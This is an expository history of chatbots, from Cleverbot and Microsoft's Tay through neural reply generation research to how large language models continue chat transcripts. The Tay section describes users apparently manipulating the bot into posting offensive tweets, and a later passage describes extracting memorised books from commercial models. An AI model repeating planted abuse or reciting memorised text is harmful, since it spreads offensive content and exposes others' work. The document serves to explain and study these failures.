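A Boing Boing reader repeated the experiment by copying text between two browser tabs, and posted the result below the interview. One copy of Cleverbot said it had three brothers, and the other asked their names. The first answered Kaj, Asger and Peter, who may well be somebody's real brothers. When asked which it liked best, it replied, "The most beautiful elf in Middle-Earth!" Nobody can verify the reader's comment, but the exchange is typical of what the method would produce. The question about a favourite could have matched conversations about anything, and the program had no record of the three brothers.

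### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. It began posting offensive messages within a day, and the company took it offline. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) blames a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which it does not identify.

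Users could have got offensive words into Tay's tweets in two ways. If a chatbot repeats text on request, a user can type a sentence and have the program post it under its own name. The program need not learn anything from this, and the sentence may never appear again. A chatbot may also store what users type, or adjust itself to it, and later produce similar text for people who did not ask for it. Jabberwacky picked up its users' habits in this second way.

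To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to see the message before each offensive tweet and check whether similar words later reached other users. Microsoft published no such analysis. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting and eventually generating offensive conversations, which suggests that both happened. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could describe either.

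Microsoft meant Tay to learn from its users. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that the company had trained Tay on anonymised public data, and that Tay would record conversations to adapt its speech to particular people. A program that adapts separately to each user may never pass one person's remarks on to another. The common story that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist may be true, but it assumes a method of learning that Microsoft never described. The company did not explain how Tay composed its replies, how quickly a conversation could change them, or whether the change affected everyone.

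### From the origin of the words to the question of intent

A threat from a person is a reason to suspect that the person intends harm, because people who intend harm are more likely to make threats than people who do not. The strength of this evidence can be written as a ratio:

P(threat | intent) / P(threat | no intent)

The top of the ratio is the probability of the threat if the speaker intends harm, and the bottom is its probability if the speaker doesn't. A ratio well above 1 makes the threat good evidence of intent. For a program that copies the reply stored with the closest matching input, the ratio is 1, because the wording of the reply doesn't affect the choice. The earlier example with five stored pairs works this way. The threat is therefore no evidence that the program intends anything.

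Copied words can still be meant as a threat. An anonymous letter made from words cut out of a newspaper is entirely copied, but somebody chose those words to frighten the person who receives it. Judging whether Cleverbot meant harm therefore requires knowing how it selects its lines, as well as knowing that they are copied. According to Existor's published description, the program picks lines for their similarity to past conversations, and the description includes nothing that represents a victim, a plan or a later action. This evidence about the design justifies the conclusion that Cleverbot had no intention to harm anyone.

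The argument is less complete for the other two systems. If somebody wrote the zoo reply in advance, the intention behind it was the writer's, and was probably to amuse. If the program retrieved the reply by the 2005 method, it selected the words because they were relevant and acceptable as an answer. Either explanation is far more plausible than a plan by the robot, but no firm conclusion is possible without a description of the 2011 software. When Tay repeated a user's sentence, the sentence is evidence about the user, but the case for sentences Tay composed itself depends on a mechanism that Microsoft kept private. The argument also needs new premises for later systems such as Bing Chat, whose threats were not copies of stored replies.

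A chatbot's threat can frighten people even if nothing intends to carry it out. The reader may be a child, or may not know how the program works. Existor suspected that a significant proportion of visitors to its sites were under 18. A visitor who reads "I know where you live" there can't tell that the line came from a stranger's joke years earlier.

The operator is responsible for this harm because it chooses the corpus, the filters and the audience, and can switch the program off. Microsoft had filtered Tay and tested it under various conditions, and users had set out to make it misbehave, but the company still took "full responsibility" for failing to foresee the attack. If the offensive words came from users, that helps explain what went wrong, but Microsoft had decided to let strangers influence what Tay published.

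### Clips and headlines

Journalists and viewers often left out context that would have made these lines less alarming. Love's article on the android opens by calling such threats "lighthearted", yet in its headline the robot "plans" to keep humans in a zoo. Electric Literature's *Philip K. Dick Robot Will “Keep You Warm and Safe in My People Zoo”* quotes the friendly opening and mentions the interviewer's laughter, but interrupts the quotation with a joking cue for terrifying music. Next Nature (2015) presented the same line as a joke. A reader who saw only Love's headline would not have known that the robot was answering a question about robots taking over the world.

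The Cornell recording was easy to misread in a similar way. BBC News' *First 'chatbot' conversation ends in argument* implies that the exchange ended there, but the students had filmed only part of it, and they doubted that they were the first to make two chatbots talk. International Business Times' *Chatbot to Chatbot Chat Turns Nasty When God is Mentioned* went further, stating that chatbots "rapidly become frustrated and annoyed with each other". Some viewers detected sexual tension between the avatars, and one thought the conversation was just like marriage. Lipson told Steele that "the reaction is the real story".

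A screenshot of one of Tay's tweets could leave out the message that prompted it, making repeated text look like a spontaneous opinion. Motherboard called Tay a "Hitler-loving AI", which attributes an attitude to the program whether it composed the words or repeated them.

A selection of quotations can mislead even when every one is accurate. By 2016 Cleverbot was handling between four and seven million interactions a day, and Existor estimated that millions of people had posted parts of their conversations online. If one reply in 10,000 sounded like a threat, the program would have produced between 400 and 700 such replies a day. People are much more likely to post those than the dull lines around them, so someone who knows Cleverbot only from the posts will think it far more menacing than its users did.

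## Replies generated word by word, 2011–2022

A retrieval-based chatbot can reply only with lines that people have already typed, so it does badly when no stored conversation resembles the current one. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) tried to compose new replies with translation software, treating a Twitter post as a sentence in a foreign language and the reply as its translation.

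### Replying as translation

Translation programs of the time were trained on pairs of sentences, one in each language, and learned which short phrases in one language tend to accompany which phrases in the other. Ritter and colleagues trained such a program on the opening post and first reply from about 1.3 million Twitter conversations. It learned that "wish me luck" goes with "good luck", and "my birthday" with "happy birthday". It then assembled replies from phrases like these, searching for a combination that suited the post and read like an ordinary tweet.

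Without changes, the translation software mostly repeated the post. When somebody wrote that they were making soup and it smelled gorgeous, the program answered, "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" People can reply to a post in so many ways that no particular phrase turns up very reliably in the replies, but words from the post often recur there. The program therefore learned to translate "soup" as "soup". To reduce this repetition, Ritter and colleagues discarded phrase pairs in which one phrase contained the other, and penalised replies for sharing words with the post.

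Ritter and colleagues also had to change how the program matched phrases. A strict version of the standard method found an average of 14 matching words per pair in a set of French sentences and their English translations, but only 1.7 in posts and replies, because people often answer one part of a post and ignore the rest. They instead paired every short phrase in a post with every short phrase in its reply, and kept the pairs that occurred together more often than expected by chance.

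For each comparison, Ritter and colleagues took 200 new posts and paid three people per post to choose the better of two replies. Most raters preferred the composed reply to one retrieved by matching old posts in about 65 percent of cases, and to one retrieved by matching old replies in 59 percent. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the program's grammatical mistakes to count against it. The composed reply also beat the one a human had sent about 15 percent of the time, even though the researchers had first removed human replies that ignored the post.

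Each of the 200 posts started a conversation, so the program had no earlier exchange to keep track of. Its only record of the conversation was the post it was answering.

### Predicting one word at a time

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, replaced the stock of phrase pairs with a single neural network. The two Google researchers used a recurrent network, which reads the context one word at a time and keeps a running state, a fixed-length list of numbers that changes with each word. In their type of network, a long short-term memory or LSTM, the central step is

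c_new = f × c_old + i × l

Here c_old is the state before the word and l is the information the word adds. The network calculates f, which sets how much of the old state to keep, and i, which sets how much of the new information to add. Both lie between 0 and 1. Each position in the list has its own f and i, so the network can preserve one number over many words while overwriting another.

At the end of the context, the state has to stand for everything the network has read. Vinyals and Le call it a "thought vector", though it is simply a summary whose form depends on what helped to predict replies during training. From this summary the network calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the first word of the reply. It picks a word, feeds that word back in, and calculates the probabilities for the next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

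p(reply | context) = p(w₁ | context) × p(w₂ | context, w₁) × p(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the replies in the corpus more probable. During training, the network always receives the real preceding words, but in use it has only the words it has produced.

A chatbot can't calculate the probability of every possible reply, so it has to search. Suppose the context is "how old are you", and the network gives "i'm" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "old" a probability of 0.3. After "i'm", it spreads the probability over many ages, and the most likely is "17" at 0.2. After "old", it gives "enough" a probability of 0.8. A greedy search takes the most likely word at each step and produces "i'm 17", with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10 (ignoring the marker that ends the reply). Beam search keeps several unfinished replies at once, so it finds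 "old enough", with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24.

Vinyals and Le trained one network on 62 million sentences from film subtitles. The subtitle files don't identify the speakers, so Vinyals and Le treated each sentence as a reply to the one before, although the same character might have spoken both. The network therefore learned from the lines of a vast number of characters without any record of who said what. It reached a perplexity of 17 on subtitles it had not seen, which means it was as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. An older method that predicted each word from the few before it scored 28.

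The network could use what a person had just typed. When someone typed "my name is david" and then asked for the name, it answered "david", and it answered "john" when the name was John. Most of the questions Vinyals and Le print do not occur in the training text, so the network was not looking up stored answers. But it said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" Both are likely answers from a film character. Cleverbot also gave inconsistent answers to these two questions, saying first that it worked in mental health and then that it had no job.

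Four judges compared the network with Cleverbot on 200 questions. At least three of them preferred the network on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60, with 20 ties and 23 disagreements. (Vinyals and Le call Cleverbot "rule-based", which does not fit Existor's account of it.) The judges compared answers one question at a time, so a contradiction between two answers could not count against either program.

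A second network, trained on a company's computer helpdesk chats, shows the same weakness in longer exchanges. A user whose browser keeps crashing says he is using Linux. The network asks whether the machine runs Windows, says that it has Linux, and then asks whether it is Windows XP or Windows 7. The user repeats that he is using Linux, and the network moves on to some Linux commands. The network's input included the conversation so far, so it already contained the user's answer. Helpdesk staff had presumably asked about Windows versions very often at that stage of a chat, and the network had learned to do the same.

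Vinyals and Le expected such failures. They wrote that people talk to exchange information, usually over more than one turn, while their network learned only to predict the next step. A question that a technician would be very likely to type may still be useless to someone who has already answered it.

### "no i'm not"

Existor tried the same approach on Cleverbot's data, intending to build a new version of the program. It used an off-the-shelf recurrent network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and trained it on 7.5 million rows of English conversation. Each conversation became a single sequence of words with markers between the lines. Existor published two short exchanges with the network and the scores of the network's highest-ranked replies.

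In one of them, the user tells the network that it isn't real, and it answers "yes i am." The user then types "you are a rnn" (recurrent neural network), which is correct. The network's best replies scored as follows.

| Reply | Score | Probability, if the score is a natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| no i'm not. | -2.13 | 12% |
| my name is cleverbot. | -3.14 | 4% |
| i don't think so. | -3.74 | 2% |
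| you are very clever. | -4.36 | 1% |

The last column assumes that each score is the natural logarithm of the whole reply's probability, because Existor says only that the number represents the probability of the words. If the scores were logarithms to base 10, the top two probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.07 percent, and if Existor averaged over the length of each reply, the percentages would also change. The ranking stays the same in every case. With natural logarithms, the four replies together account for about 20 percent, so most of the probability went to other replies that were each less likely.

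The 12 percent is the network's estimate of how likely the reply is at this point in this kind of conversation, not of the chance that the network is something other than a recurrent network. Two of the four replies are false denials, and none is the true answer, "yes i am". The training data would have been full of such denials from Cleverbot's users and Cleverbot itself. A true statement about the network would have scored well only if people in the corpus often typed it.

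The same applies to lines that look like conversational grounding. In the other exchange, the user says "give me an example" and the network replies, "example of what?" Between people, this would be a request for repair, like "Duveen?", from a listener who knows what is missing. To produce it, the network needed only to have learned that people often respond to such requests this way. The user's clarification, "of life the universe or anything", does not lead to a better answer. The network ranks "me" first, "no?" second and "atheist" fourth.

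### Why likely replies are dull

Neural chatbots soon became known for answering almost everything with "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, showed this with a network trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. They asked it "How old are you?" and ranked the replies by average log probability per word, where closer to zero is better. "I don't know" came first at -0.79, followed by "I'm fine" at -1.06. Actual ages scored lower, with "Twenty-five" at -1.64 and "Five" at -1.66. In another test, four phrases, three of them beginning with "I don't", made up 32 percent of the network's output.

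In the earlier example, "old enough" beat "i'm 17" for the same reason. Many specific answers can fit a question equally well, so they split the probability between them. A vague answer has fewer rivals, and because it suits many more questions, it appears far more often in the training data. "I don't know" occurred in 0.45 percent of the subtitle sentences, a high rate for one phrase in such a varied collection.

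Li and colleagues proposed to subtract a penalty for being likely in general:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ × log p(reply)

The second probability does not depend on the message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.10 after a question about age and 0.05 in general, while "i'm 17" has 0.04 after the question and 0.001 in general. Without the penalty, "I don't know" ranks higher. With λ at 0.5 and natural logarithms, it scores -0.80 and "i'm 17" scores 0.24, so the specific answer ranks first. The idea comes from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. A reply with high mutual information reveals something about which message it answers.

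The penalty falls on fluent sentences as well as dull ones, because both are likely in general, so the network began to choose ungrammatical replies, which it penalized less. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of a reply. A second version let the network produce a long list of candidates as usual, then moved up those from which another network could best predict the original message. For example, "How old are you?" is hard to predict from "I don't know" and much easier to predict from "Twenty-five". Both versions changed only how the program chose among replies, without retraining the network that produced them.

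The resulting replies were more varied. For the subtitle network, the first version more than tripled the ratio of different words to total words. Human judges comparing replies to 1,000 Twitter messages preferred the second version to the uncorrected network by a modest margin, though Li and colleagues had told them to favour replies specific to the message.

Correcting the network's dull replies made its lack of a self-model easier to see. The corrected network's best answers to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four", "15" and "Five", and the names it gave included Peter, Tyler, Daniel and "Blue!" A program that always answers "I don't know" never contradicts itself, but one that gives an age needs some means of giving the same age next time, which the correction did not supply.

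Hostile lines came from the same source, since film characters often answer "What are you doing?" with hostility. The uncorrected network's ten or so best answers to that question included "Get out of here" and "Get out of the way", and the corrected one gave "I told you to shut up." The earlier argument about threats and intent needs a small change here because a generative chatbot, unlike the copying program in that argument, scores the wording of its reply, so a threat becomes more probable in some contexts than in others. But these are the contexts in which characters in the corpus made threats, whether or not a threat serves any function in the program. A threat from such a network is therefore evidence about its training text and the message before it, and almost no evidence of a plan.

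### Scrambling the history

The helpdesk network produced a question about Windows even though its input contained the word "Linux". In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the conversation such networks use. They trained networks on normal conversations, then shuffled, reversed or deleted parts of the earlier lines and measured how much the perplexity of the real next line rose. If a network depends on the order of the lines, for instance, its predictions should get much worse when the lines are out of order.

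They compared three designs. The first was a recurrent network like that of Vinyals and Le. The second added attention, which lets the network weigh each word of the context as it composes a reply, instead of relying on a single summary. The third was a small transformer, which uses attention throughout and has no running state. (Large language models use the same design on a far greater scale.) Each network was trained on four collections of dialogue in turn.

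Many kinds of damage to the earlier lines of a conversation made little difference. On a collection of everyday conversations, the transformer's perplexity was 28.7. Shuffling the words within every earlier line raised it by 0.15, and deleting the first line raised it by 0.27. In one example set in a clothes shop, the recurrent network with attention replied "How much is it?" whether the words of the customer's request for a silk coat were in order or shuffled. Deleting the most recent line raised perplexity more, by 2.4 for the transformer and about 5 for the recurrent networks.

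Sankar and colleagues concluded that the networks use far from all the information available to them, but the results varied by network and by collection. On a collection of small talk, reversing the order of the lines raised the plain recurrent network's perplexity from 43 to 56, but the transformer's by only 1.4. In another collection, two people compare lists of friends to find the one they have in common, a task that depends on what both have said so far. When Sankar and colleagues removed all but the last line of the history, the transformer's perplexity nearly tripled, from 10.6 to 30.7, so the networks could use earlier lines when predicting the next one required it.

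Replies in small talk often don't require the conversation history. "How much is it?" makes sense in a shop whatever garment the customer asked for, and a human might also predict it from the jumbled words. Sankar and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how small a rise in perplexity would count as good use of the history. Perplexity is also an average over all the words. In "I retired last year, at 66", only a few words conflict with an earlier claim to be 17, so overlooking the conflict would raise a network's perplexity only slightly. Networks are trained on the same average, so training does little to teach them consistency. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) responded to these results by changing the training objective, using damaged histories to make networks more sensitive to the real ones.

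The networks were also tiny, with two layers each, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledged that better ones might exist. The results describe the small chatbots of the 2010s, and researchers would have to repeat the test on a large language model to learn whether they hold there.

### A vector for each speaker

Other researchers tried to give the chatbot one identity. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), Li, Galley and colleagues began by questioning a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. Its replies gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and described it as born in Canada and raised in Texas. They gave its age as 16 in answer to "How old are you?" and 18 in answer to "What's your age?" The researchers described the likeliest reply as a consensus of everyone in the training data, thousands of people who did not share a home town.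 *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a later account of this research, attributes the inconsistency to choosing replies by likelihood, using a model that cannot represent whether they come from the same speaker.

Their remedy was to give each speaker a vector, which is a list of numbers. They collected the replies of 74,003 Twitter users, about 92 from each on average, and set each user's vector to random values. The network received the user's vector along with each word as it generated a reply. Training adjusted the vectors along with the rest of the network, so they came to reflect whatever helped predict each user's replies, without anyone labelling the users by age or country. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, compares speaker vectors with the word vectors such networks already used. People who talk alike end up with similar vectors, just as words with similar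 uses do.

The network could therefore predict facts that a user had never stated. If Rob writes like people who often mention England, his vector will be close to theirs, and "England" becomes a more likely answer when somebody asks where he lives. Without the vector, the network would tend to output the most common country in the training data.

Adding the vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. Li and colleagues also reported that human judges found the answers more consistent. In another experiment, with scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, they combined the speaker's and listener's vectors, because a character like Ross talks differently to his sister than to his girlfriend.

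A speaker vector makes some answers more likely, but it cannot rule any out. Rob's vector may raise the probability of "England" and still leave a good chance of "Madrid", depending on how somebody phrases the question. The vector also stays the same throughout a conversation, so it does not record that the program has just claimed to be 17. It helps with one of the three jobs of a self-model, fixing who "I" refers to, but it does not store commitments or check new statements against old ones.

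### Written profiles and a detector for contradictions

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used written profiles instead. They paid people to chat in pairs, each playing a character described in a short profile, and published the resulting conversations, about 10,900 of them averaging 15 turns each, as PersonaChat. A network trained on these conversations could take a profile as part of its input, so a designer could give it a new character by writing a few sentences. Facts about the character are also explicit in a profile, rather than implicit in a list of numbers as they are in a speaker vector.

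One of the sample conversations shows the problem profiles were meant to solve. The program, which apparently had no access to its profile, says it is allergic to pets, and the person soon remarks, "Funny that you just told me you have no pets". A profile that mentioned the allergy might have prevented this. But a profile covers only a few facts, and the program generates many more as it talks. If the profile doesn't include a brother, the program can still mention one and later deny having one.

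Catching these contradictions requires comparing each new line with what the speaker said before. Nie, Williamson and colleagues built a detector for this and a collection called DECODE to train it (*I like fish, especially dolphins*, 2020). They showed paid workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said. The workers wrote 17,713 such conversations and marked the contradictory lines. Nie and colleagues added an equal number without contradictions.

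They then compared two designs for the detector. The first took the whole conversation as a single text, with markers for the speakers. The second paired the new line with each earlier line by the same speaker, scored every pair separately, and took the highest score as the probability of a contradiction. In the invented exchange about ages, the second design would compare "I retired last year, at 66" directly with "I'm 17", however many lines about work came between them.

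On conversations written by the workers, the whole-text detector was right 97 percent of the time and the pairwise detector 93 percent. On conversations between people and real chatbots, the whole-text detector was right 70 percent of the time and the pairwise detector 85 percent. The whole-text detector did worse there because it had learned to recognise the way workers write a contradicting line. When Nie and colleagues removed the contradiction by deleting the earlier lines that the last one contradicted, the whole-text detector still reported one about two-thirds of the time. The pairwise detector made this mistake in about a fifth of cases.

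Nie and colleagues used the pairwise detector on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion adjustable numbers, far more than the earlier networks had. BlenderBot produced several candidate replies, and the program chose one that the detector did not flag. The share of replies that human judges considered contradictory fell from 38 to 32 percent with one method of producing candidates, and from 32 to 26 percent with another. These rates are high because the researchers chose the test conversations so that half contained a contradiction. In the raw conversations with various chatbots, 381 of 8,933 lines were contradictions, even though the researchers had asked some of the people to provoke contradictions.

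The second method chose from 40 candidate replies. The detector flagged only 1 percent of the final choices, but people found a contradiction in 26 percent. The program had found replies that passed the detector, which is easier than finding consistent ones. The detector also raised many false alarms. In the raw conversations, it caught 74 percent of the contradictions, but only about a quarter of the lines it flagged actually contained one.

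As Nie and colleagues point out, comparing only one speaker's lines leaves out what the other speaker said. If a person asks "So you have two children?" and the chatbot answers "Yes", the detector receives only the "Yes", so a later claim to be childless doesn't contradict any line on its list. The detector therefore checks part of a self-model and none of the common ground that depends on both speakers. It also would not have stopped "I know where you live", which is compatible with being either 17 or 66.

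### Taking on the partner's identity

A chatbot can also confuse itself with the person it is talking to. *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens in a version of BlenderBot further trained on a fantasy role-playing game. The program received the names of both characters and descriptions of its own character and the setting. In one conversation it played a guest who meets a thief in a barn. The thief says that he means no harm, and the guest replies, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!", and announces that he has come to steal. For the word after "I am your", the network gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23.

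This is a new kind of threatening line because the network generated it instead of copying one that a person had written. It also does not fit the character who speaks it. The network seems to have produced it because "thief" was prominent in the context and is closely associated with stealing. Shuster and colleagues link such mistakes to language models' general tendency to repeat what they have read. The reply about the gorgeous-smelling soup, ten years earlier, had a similar cause.

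People held about 100 conversations with each version of the program and marked any line in which it mistook its identity. The basic version made this mistake in 6.5 percent of its lines but in 35 percent of conversations, because a conversation counted as mistaken if even one of the program's six or seven lines was. Human players made the mistake in 1.3 percent of lines and 5 percent of conversations.

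The model's short memory was an obvious possible cause of the mistakes. The basic version could take in only 128 tokens, so the description of its character dropped out of the context after a few turns. Its lines then became less typical of the character as the conversation went on, an early and crude form of persona drift. Shuster and colleagues extended the limit to 1,024 tokens, enough for the whole conversation and all the descriptions. The mistakes did not decrease, so having the description in the context was not enough for the model to use it. The extended version made mistakes in 7.4 percent of lines and 38 percent of conversations, and its difference from the basic version was small enough to be chance.

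In another experiment, Shuster and colleagues trained the network to name the speaking character as well as compose replies. From its internal numbers, it could pick the right character out of 427 in 87 percent of cases. Yet a version trained this way confused its identity in 10 percent of its lines, more often than without this training. The network had the information needed to avoid the mistake, but that information had little influence on the words it produced. A separate attempt to penalise out-of-character words during training did not help either.

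Two other changes reduced the mistakes. Shuster and colleagues found that the basic network's attention gave most weight to words shared by the context and the reply, and almost none to the characters' names, so they added a step in which the network attends again to its character's description and both names before choosing each word. With this step and the longer context, the network made mistakes in 4 percent of lines. They also trained a separate classifier to recognise which character would say a given line and used it to choose among candidate replies, much as Nie and colleagues had used their detector. A short-context version with both changes made mistakes in 2.2 percent of lines (2.4 percent in one passage of the paper) and 15 percent of conversations. The people talking to it also rated it more engaging than the basic version.

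That is still three times the human rate per conversation, and it covers only one kind of mistake. The classifier estimates how likely a guest is to say a line, so it can block a line in which a guest announces that he is a thief. It would not catch a guest who mentions two sons and later claims to have no children, because a guest might say either. The contradiction detector might catch that error, but it works outside the chatbot and checks only finished replies. Neither method let the program check whether the other speaker had understood it.

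## How a language model continues a chat transcript, 2020–2026

The neural chatbots of the 2010s learned from collections of dialogue such as film subtitles and Twitter conversations. Developers train large language models on almost any text they can collect, from novels to computer code, and the model continues a conversation as it would any other document. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made this approach widely known. When given a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question, it would often answer in the same style.

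### One reply, token by token

A chatbot of this kind needs a way to write a conversation as a single text. *OpenAI harmony response format* describes the format OpenAI uses for its downloadable gpt-oss models. Each message opens with a marker and the name of a role. The role is "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's, "system" for basic facts such as the date, "developer" for instructions from whoever built the chatbot, and "tool" for results from other software. Other markers show where the content of each message begins and ends.

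The standard system message starts with the sentence "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." A developer who wants a different identity writes it into the developer message. Either way, the chatbot's identity is part of the text that the model continues, like the written profiles in PersonaChat.

In an example from OpenAI, a person types "What is 2 + 2?" The software adds the question as a user message, followed by a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues the text from there. The model can write either speaker's messages, and the marker determines whose comes next. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models.

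At each step the network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary. The operator sets T, the temperature. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 87.9, 11.9 and 0.2 percent, so unlikely tokens become much rarer. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

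The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next. Earlier neural chatbots often searched for the most probable whole reply, but chat services usually draw each token at random, so the same question can get different answers.

In OpenAI's example, the model first generates a short note saying that the question is simple arithmetic, labelled as reasoning that the user should not see. It then generates "2 + 2 = 4." and a marker that ends the reply, and the software stops the loop.

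### What remains for the next turn

The person now asks, "What about 9 / 2?" The software combines the old question, the old answer, the new question and the opening of another assistant message into a new text, which the model continues. "What about" makes sense only after the earlier question, which is still in the context.

The transcript is the main thing that persists. The network's adjustable numbers do not change during a conversation. Services usually keep some of the network's calculations, because reprocessing the whole text for every token would be slow. For each token, a transformer calculates vectors that later tokens use through attention. In a chat model, a token uses only the tokens before it, so adding text at the end does not change the earlier vectors, and the service can cache them. Deleting the cache would delay the next reply but, apart from rounding errors, would not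 change its probabilities.

Some services also save notes about a user, such as a name or an occupation, and insert them into the text of later conversations. The model receives these notes as tokens in its context, like all its other input.

The model's working from earlier turns can also be lost. OpenAI tells developers to drop it once the model has given a final answer, except in turns where the model called a tool. Anything the model decided in the dropped working but left out of its answer is then missing from the next turn. Text that no longer fits within the context limit is lost too, though current limits are far larger than BlenderBot's 128 tokens.

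Hugging Face describes how software can write the beginning of an assistant message and have the model finish it. The tokens contain no record of who wrote them, so a developer could insert "I'm 17" as an earlier reply, and the model would continue much as if it had generated the line itself. The chatbot's earlier commitments remain available in the transcript, but whether its next reply is consistent with them depends on the probabilities the network calculates, which depend on its training.

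### What the two stages of training contribute

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a news report or an argument between characters in a novel, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how to make a chatbot from a base model without further training. A developer writes an introduction to a dialogue, describes the chatbot's part in it, and adds some sample lines, each with the speaker's name and a colon. The user's message follows this script, which the user doesn't see. The most plausible continuation is a reply that suits the character described. But the training text includes abuse and threats, so a chatbot built this way is liable to produce unacceptable replies.

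Developers use post-training to try to prevent this. They first train the base model on example conversations in the chat format. They then usually have it generate replies, which people or another model rate, and adjust the network to make highly rated replies more probable. This changes the same numbers that pretraining set, and the finished chatbot still draws one token after another. The network also comes to depend on the markers used in training. Hugging Face describes two chat models built from the same base model with different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes such models perform far worse.

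Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have proposed a general account of the two stages. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, the company compares talking to a chatbot with talking to a character in a story that the AI generates. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open whether this account covers everything a model does, or whether some of its behaviour has a source outside the Assistant. (Other researchers have measured how far a model's internal state drifts from this default character.)

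The invented exchange about ages shows the difference between pretraining and post-training. A model can learn from pretraining that a 17-year-old is very unlikely to have retired. Post-training makes the model likely to answer a question about its age by saying that it is an AI and has no age.

### General patterns and memorised passages

A language model uses stored numbers to calculate probabilities for any context, including contexts that never occurred in its training text. It has no list of sentences to copy from, unlike Cleverbot, which reuses other people's lines whole. Judging by Existor's figures on repeated lines, most conversations become unique within a few lines, so the training text usually contains no matching passage. The model has to rely on patterns that hold across many texts, such as the relation between age and retirement.

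The same numbers can still encode some passages almost word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an attempt to recover fourteen books from four commercial models. In most experiments, the researchers supplied the opening of a book and had the model continue. The output usually matched at least part of the first chapter, then often diverged from the real text. However, they recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from the beginning of later chapters revealed more memorised text, so the main experiments understate how much of these books the models had retained. The researchers chose conditions to bring out long extracts, so the results don't show how often a model recites somebody's words in an ordinary chat.

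A language model generates a memorised passage one token at a time, like any other text. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, random sampling reproduces a 100-token passage with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about one in 38,000. To reproduce a long passage verbatim, the model must therefore assign almost every correct token a probability close to 1. This is plausible for a famous book that appears many times in the training text, but much less so for a remark that somebody typed once. A company can't remove a memorised passage by deleting a row from a database, as Existor could with a line in Cleverbot's corpus.

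### Models that consult documents

A language model can also use retrieval, so it is easy to confuse with a retrieval-based chatbot. In another of OpenAI's examples, a person asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model generates a request to a weather program and then a marker that stops the loop. The software runs the program, adds the result (sunny and 20 degrees) to the transcript as a tool message, and runs the model again on the longer transcript. With a search tool, the software adds passages from documents instead, which the tool may well find by cosine similarity.

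Cleverbot prints the line it retrieves, whereas a language model receives the retrieved text as part of its context and composes a reply. It can therefore combine several documents, put them in simpler words or misreport them. Even a grounded reply, meaning one that the retrieved text supports, can miss the person's question, as the help-desk chatbot's did.

### Twenty questions without an object

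Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing chatbots as role-playing, so that people could keep using everyday words like "believes" and "wants" without implying that a language model has beliefs and wants as people do. On their account, the chatbot's character has beliefs and wants as a character in a play does, but the underlying model does not. The training text contains a vast number of characters and their stories, so when a conversation resembles the start of a familiar story, the model is more likely to produce the next step of that story. A user can steer the chatbot, perhaps without noticing, into a role its designers never intended.

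A language model produces a probability distribution over possible continuations of a chat. Many different characters could have spoken the lines so far, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues find the comparison with an actor misleading in one respect, because an actor studies a single part in advance. They compare the process to improvised theatre, where performers discover their characters as the scene goes on.

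"Role play with large language models" uses the game of twenty questions as its main illustration. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot generates answers that fit its previous answers. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates this last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

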